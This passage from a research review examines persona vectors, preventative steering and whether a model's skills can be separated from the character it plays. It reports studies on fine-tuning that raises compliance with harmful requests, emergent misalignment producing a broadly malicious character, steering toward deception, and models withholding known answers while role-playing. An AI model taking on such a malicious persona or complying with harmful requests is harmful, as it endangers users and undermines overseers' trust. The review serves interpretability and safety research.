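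A persona learned through fine-tuning can be transferred from one model to another, within limits. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts a model's original weights from those of a copy fine-tuned on a trait, then merges the scaled difference into other models. This only makes sense if the two models' weights correspond. The adapters in *Persona Cartography* come from finished assistants, but they still worked on a blend only a quarter of the way from the base model to the assistant. They seemed to fail on blends closer to the base model, though a model with so little assistant training may be unable to answer a questionnaire.

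### Steering during training

*Persona vectors*, which introduced the usual method for finding trait directions, also used these directions to control unwanted personality changes during training. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune a model, then remove it afterwards. For example, if the training data contain many invented facts, a vector that already pushes the model towards inventing facts means the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data.

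Earlier tests of preventative steering had checked whether the model kept its capabilities. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also checked whether it still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination and, separately, on data that encouraged sycophancy. During fine-tuning, they added the vector for that trait at strengths from 0 to 3, where 0 means ordinary fine-tuning. Their main safety measure was the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, that the model carried out.

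| Model | Harmful compliance, strength 0 | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 | MMLU across all strengths and both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector meant to prevent hallucination almost eliminated harmful compliance, while MMLU stayed within a range of 0.7 points. The model still hallucinated heavily. In all three models, most of the fall in compliance had already happened at a strength of 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. Coherence didn't drop either. Checking only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have missed the fall in harmful compliance, which was the intervention's largest effect.

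One possible explanation is that the vector includes a general tendency to answer instead of declining, which would also matter when someone asks for help with a crime. The recipe builds the vector by comparing answers the model makes up with answers in which it admits it doesn't know, so the difference could include that tendency. Tang and colleagues suggest only that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

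Results on other safety tests were less impressive. On the unsafe requests in XSTest, compliance levelled off at about 25–30% in Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama, HarmBench compliance fell to a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again at higher strengths.

The sycophancy vector reduced its own trait more but had smaller and less consistent effects on refusal. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-14B, it stayed at 48% on HarmBench and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, while the score on a third test, StrongREJECT, where lower is better, fell from 67% to 61%. In every model, at least two of the tests differed in the direction of the change.

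The large fall in compliance in the hallucination experiment also started from an unusually high level. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% of the HarmBench requests after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, compared with 20% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal by themselves, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues didn't report safety scores for the original models, so it is unclear whether the steered models ended up more cautious than before fine-tuning.

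Each figure comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so small differences such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% may be noise. The fall from 72.3% to 4.4% is probably not noise, especially since the other two models also showed large falls. But the fall could still have little to do with hallucination, because adding any large vector during fine-tuning might interfere with what the model learns from the data. The study had no control vector to test for this. Repeating the fine-tuning with a random vector of the same length would help rule it out.

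## Is skill part of the character?

Some of the leakage in these experiments may come from how researchers define the factors. If a property belongs to two factors, no method can change one factor without changing the other. Speech has several such properties, and researchers have had to assign each one to a factor.

### When two factors share a sound

An accent belongs to the speaker but changes how words sound, which is why native and non-native speakers remained separate in every version of TVTSyn's content code. Pitch depends on the speaker's voice, but in Mandarin it also distinguishes words. "Ma" means "mother" with a high level tone and "scold" with a falling one. In English, a rising pitch can turn "you're leaving" into a question, but some people habitually end statements that way too, so the same rise can be either content or a speaker's habit.

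One solution is to split the property. The version of AutoVC with separate pitch took the pitch range from the target speaker and the intonation from the source. In other cases, where the property belongs depends on the purpose. A dubbing studio may want to keep an actor's accent, while a system for disguising witnesses should remove it. Probes can't determine where a property belongs, because they respond to anything that correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may only be recognising individual words.

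### Physicians, children and careful people

Knowledge is often part of a persona. A physician who has never heard of insulin is unconvincing, and so is a six-year-old who can explain how it works. But the knowledge a character should have is different from the knowledge the network can use. If we count the former as persona and the latter as capability, the schoolboy's answer of 52 is good acting. There would be leakage if playing him left the network unable to reach 62, or if he kept giving the right answer when he was supposed to be careless.

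Carefulness is harder to assign to persona or capability because it is both a trait and a cause of correct answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of sums wrong at the first attempt, and checking its work cuts that to 5%. A careful character who checks 80% of sums will get 6% wrong, while a careless one who checks 20% will get 9% wrong. Their arithmetic is equally good, and the gap disappears if researchers compare only the sums that both characters checked. Steering a model towards carefulness could raise its accuracy in the same way, and researchers could not prevent that gain without removing part of the trait.

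### Disposition and knowledge in steering

If a character combines manner with knowledge, one may be easier to steer than the other. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, character types such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. The study computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

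| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering changes dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A trait affects how a model talks about any subject, so a single direction can control it. Playing Curie also requires facts, such as her discovery of radium, and they argue that a Curie vector doesn't bring up those facts unless the context already has.

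They didn't test this explanation, and the method may be responsible. Each vector averages activations over 20 questions. A modest tone could be present in all of Curie's answers and so remain in the average, but radium would come up in only a few, so averaging would weaken it. A prompt also puts her name in the text, where the model can use it to recall facts about her at every later step.

Character types also fit the explanation poorly, since playing a pirate takes little specialist knowledge. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, so general disruption may account for part of the gap. A better test would be to steer the model towards Curie and ask who discovered radium. A correct answer would show that the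 model still had the knowledge but hadn't included it in its earlier responses.

### Playing someone who knows more or less

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski et al., 2023) found that models did better when playing an expert in the relevant subject than when playing an expert in another. When models played children of different ages in a simple game, they also explored their options in ways that resembled children's development. Skill therefore seemed to depend on the character. But comparing two experts can't show whether playing the relevant expert improved performance or playing the other one reduced it.

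*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes comparing a model playing an expert with the same model playing no role, and requires the expert to do at least as well. Hu and colleagues' expert prompts failed this test on MMLU. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which persona labels had small, unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy.

Models have more trouble playing someone who knows less. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil aged 10 or 11, who might get some answers wrong. Real pupils in the fourth to sixth grades averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's.

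Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children, chosen because the child had broken its assigned profile at least once. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 67% of the violations involved knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had. Another 8% to 12% involved too much self-awareness, such as a child noticing the misconception it was supposed to hold.

Such failures could mean that a model misjudges what its character knows. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with scenes containing a secret. In one, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where a mirror has been hidden. A companion then asks what they said. To correct for guessing, Zhang paired each scene with a twin containing a different secret and subtracted the rate at which models named the twin's secret.

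When 11 open-weight models played characters who heard speech in a language they didn't know, the characters revealed what was said 66.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was 68.4 points in the scenes where the model, when asked separately, correctly said that the character couldn't understand. So the models could usually identify the limits of the character's knowledge but didn't keep to them when playing the character.

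Models can largely avoid this failure. Five of six proprietary models stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26.0 to 3.0 with more reasoning effort. But good behaviour could depend on small details of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B never revealed unheard speech with one prompt format, but its rate rose to 62 points when the same information was laid out differently.

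Zhang stopped the leak by giving the model only what the character could perceive. Balog and Bakken also narrowed the gap with real pupils by limiting how many statements from the text the model could keep before it answered. Both methods restrict information, as AutoVC's bottleneck does, instead of relying on the model to ignore what it has read. But they only work on information in the prompt, and the ability to add is stored in the model itself. For that kind of knowledge, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes using a second model to check whether the character would know a fact or method and, if not, to have the first model answer again.

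### Is the right answer still in the activations?

When a model plays an ignorant character convincingly, its answers can't show whether the knowledge is unavailable or held back. Mallen and colleagues found the right answers inside models that were answering wrongly as Bob, but they had trained the models to make those errors. Two studies from 2026 looked inside models that were given their role in the prompt.

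In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day, so it should answer every question wrongly. Accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. They had already found a direction in the model's representations that separated true answers from false ones in ordinary conversation. On opposite day, this direction reversed, and false answers scored as true. The direction probably tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

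The researchers then trained a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts that could separate true from false in either setting. The model's representations therefore still contained this information, although the first probe's results had suggested otherwise.

Even the new direction reversed on some questions. In one scripted conversation, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the direction now scored the false answers as true. On general facts, accuracy was still 95.0%, and the direction mostly still scored true answers as true. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction reversed as the speaker changed. A role can therefore change how a model represents claims central to that role without changing how it represents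 most other facts.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 15 historical characters, including Darwin. It used false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. A truth probe scored each claim on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but what it represented as true changed little.

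Training could change it more. The researchers also challenged the model on a false claim it had apparently just made, to see whether it would defend the claim.

| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

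Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The last row uses a different set of false claims, and its probe figure covers only the claims about historical atrocities. Neutral claims barely moved, so even the largest shift affected claims related to the malicious character much more than ordinary knowledge.

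The probe may partly measure plausibility. After training on the 300 answers, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, but training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start. Sturgeon and colleagues also read the activations while the model processed a user's message, which could have affected the results. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin found in a small experiment that activations on the user's words hardly depended on which character was answering. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the claims in the model's own replies.

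Neither study shows a model working out an answer and then withholding it. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the word "yes" or "no", after the answer had been supplied, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored finished statements. Because the text already contained an answer, the model only had to recognise a number such as 62 as correct, which is easier than calculating it.

For the careless schoolboy, researchers could train a probe to detect correct sums in the model's ordinary activations, then apply it just before the schoolboy answers. They would need to check that the probe wasn't picking up information already in the question. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for spelling, where a probe that detects a word's last letter may be picking up a fact stored with the word. A fair control would be to show the model 27 and 35 without asking for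 their sum.

Finding the correct answer with a probe wouldn't show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this distinction for models told to answer falsely. Changing the hidden answer would test whether the model uses it. If the model produces the schoolboy's 52 by adding a mistake to 62, changing the hidden 62 to 72 should change his reply to 62.

### One simulator, many characters

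At least three accounts of what a persona is lead to different predictions about whether it can be separated from skill. One is the simulator view, which Beckmann and Butlin trace to Janus (2022) and to Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On this view, a language model generates a vast range of characters but isn't any of them. The capabilities those characters use would belong to the model.

If skill belongs to the model rather than to the character it plays, changing the character should leave every skill available. When an ignorant character answers wrongly, the right answer should often still be readable from the model's representations. Characters should still perform differently, since a good simulation includes their errors. Prompted roles have only a weak effect on truth probes, which fits this view.

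The best objection to treating the model as a pure simulator is that some characters are much more than temporary performances. Training on different kinds of bad advice can produce a similar malicious character, which appears even in unrelated conversations. This training also changes the model's representations of truth, whereas prompting it to play Darwin mostly does not. It is not obvious why a pure simulator would produce one character so consistently.

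### Training that selects a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains why training favours some characters. A language model first learns a distribution over possible characters, and later training acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. For example, a model trained to use archaic bird names may start to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, because someone who used those names probably lived then.

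This account predicts that skill and character will often change together during training. Training on wrong sums could make the Assistant careless elsewhere, if carelessness is the most likely explanation for the errors. But context can prevent this. When researchers trained a model on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, the model didn't become broadly malicious, because writing the code was no longer a sign of malice. By the same reasoning, training on wrong sums should do less damage to the Assistant if it gives them while playing a schoolboy.

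Skill can also be part of the selected character. Models learn the syntax for using Anthropic's software tools only in later training, and Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. The character's knowledge affects what the model does, but only within the limits of the network's abilities, so an Assistant meant to be good at counting letters will fail if the network can't count them.

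The strongest challenge comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers however it reaches them. In a LessWrong discussion of *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post about artificial superintelligence, one commenter argues that this training builds skill outside any persona. On this view, the parts of the network that imitate people do little to help it reason better than any person can, so training strengthens other parts. If so, researchers could change a strong reasoning model's persona with little effect on its reasoning.

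Another commenter replies that the same training also strengthens traits such as focus and diligence, which would keep skill and character linked. Neither commenter offers an experiment. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether later training adds new abilities. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that a large increase in later training could make their account less complete.

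### Personas as regions

Beckmann and Butlin consider a third account, in which a persona is a region of activation space where the model tends to settle and which is hard to leave. They propose three candidates: the helpful Assistant, the malicious character, and "Aura", a character who claims to be conscious. On this account, persona directions determine which of the network's learned patterns of inference are active. A role such as Darwin is shallower, and the model can take it on while remaining the Assistant.

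On this account, changing a role should leave skill mostly intact, while moving to another region could make some skills inaccessible without deleting them. Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that personas share most of their circuits, because a network has limited capacity. Intervening on a persona direction would then also affect other characters and their skills, and these side effects would be hard to avoid.

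In a second small experiment, they tested how a persona persists through a conversation. They let Qwen 3 32B read a conversation in which it had become Aura, then edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards the Assistant. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies to "who are you?" before the edit, and a language model in all ten afterwards. The persona evidently depended on those stored activations, but the experiment didn't test whether the edit changed any skill.

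The account's main weakness is the lack of evidence for boundaries between regions. The map of persona space comes from one study, in which Lu and colleagues averaged away the variation within each of 275 roles. If characters shade gradually into one another, any boundary between regions is the researchers' choice. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that a model's representation of truth depends on its persona. Lampinen and colleagues found this for questions about chakras and consciousness, but the representation of general facts, which are closer to what a skill test measures, mostly stayed the same.
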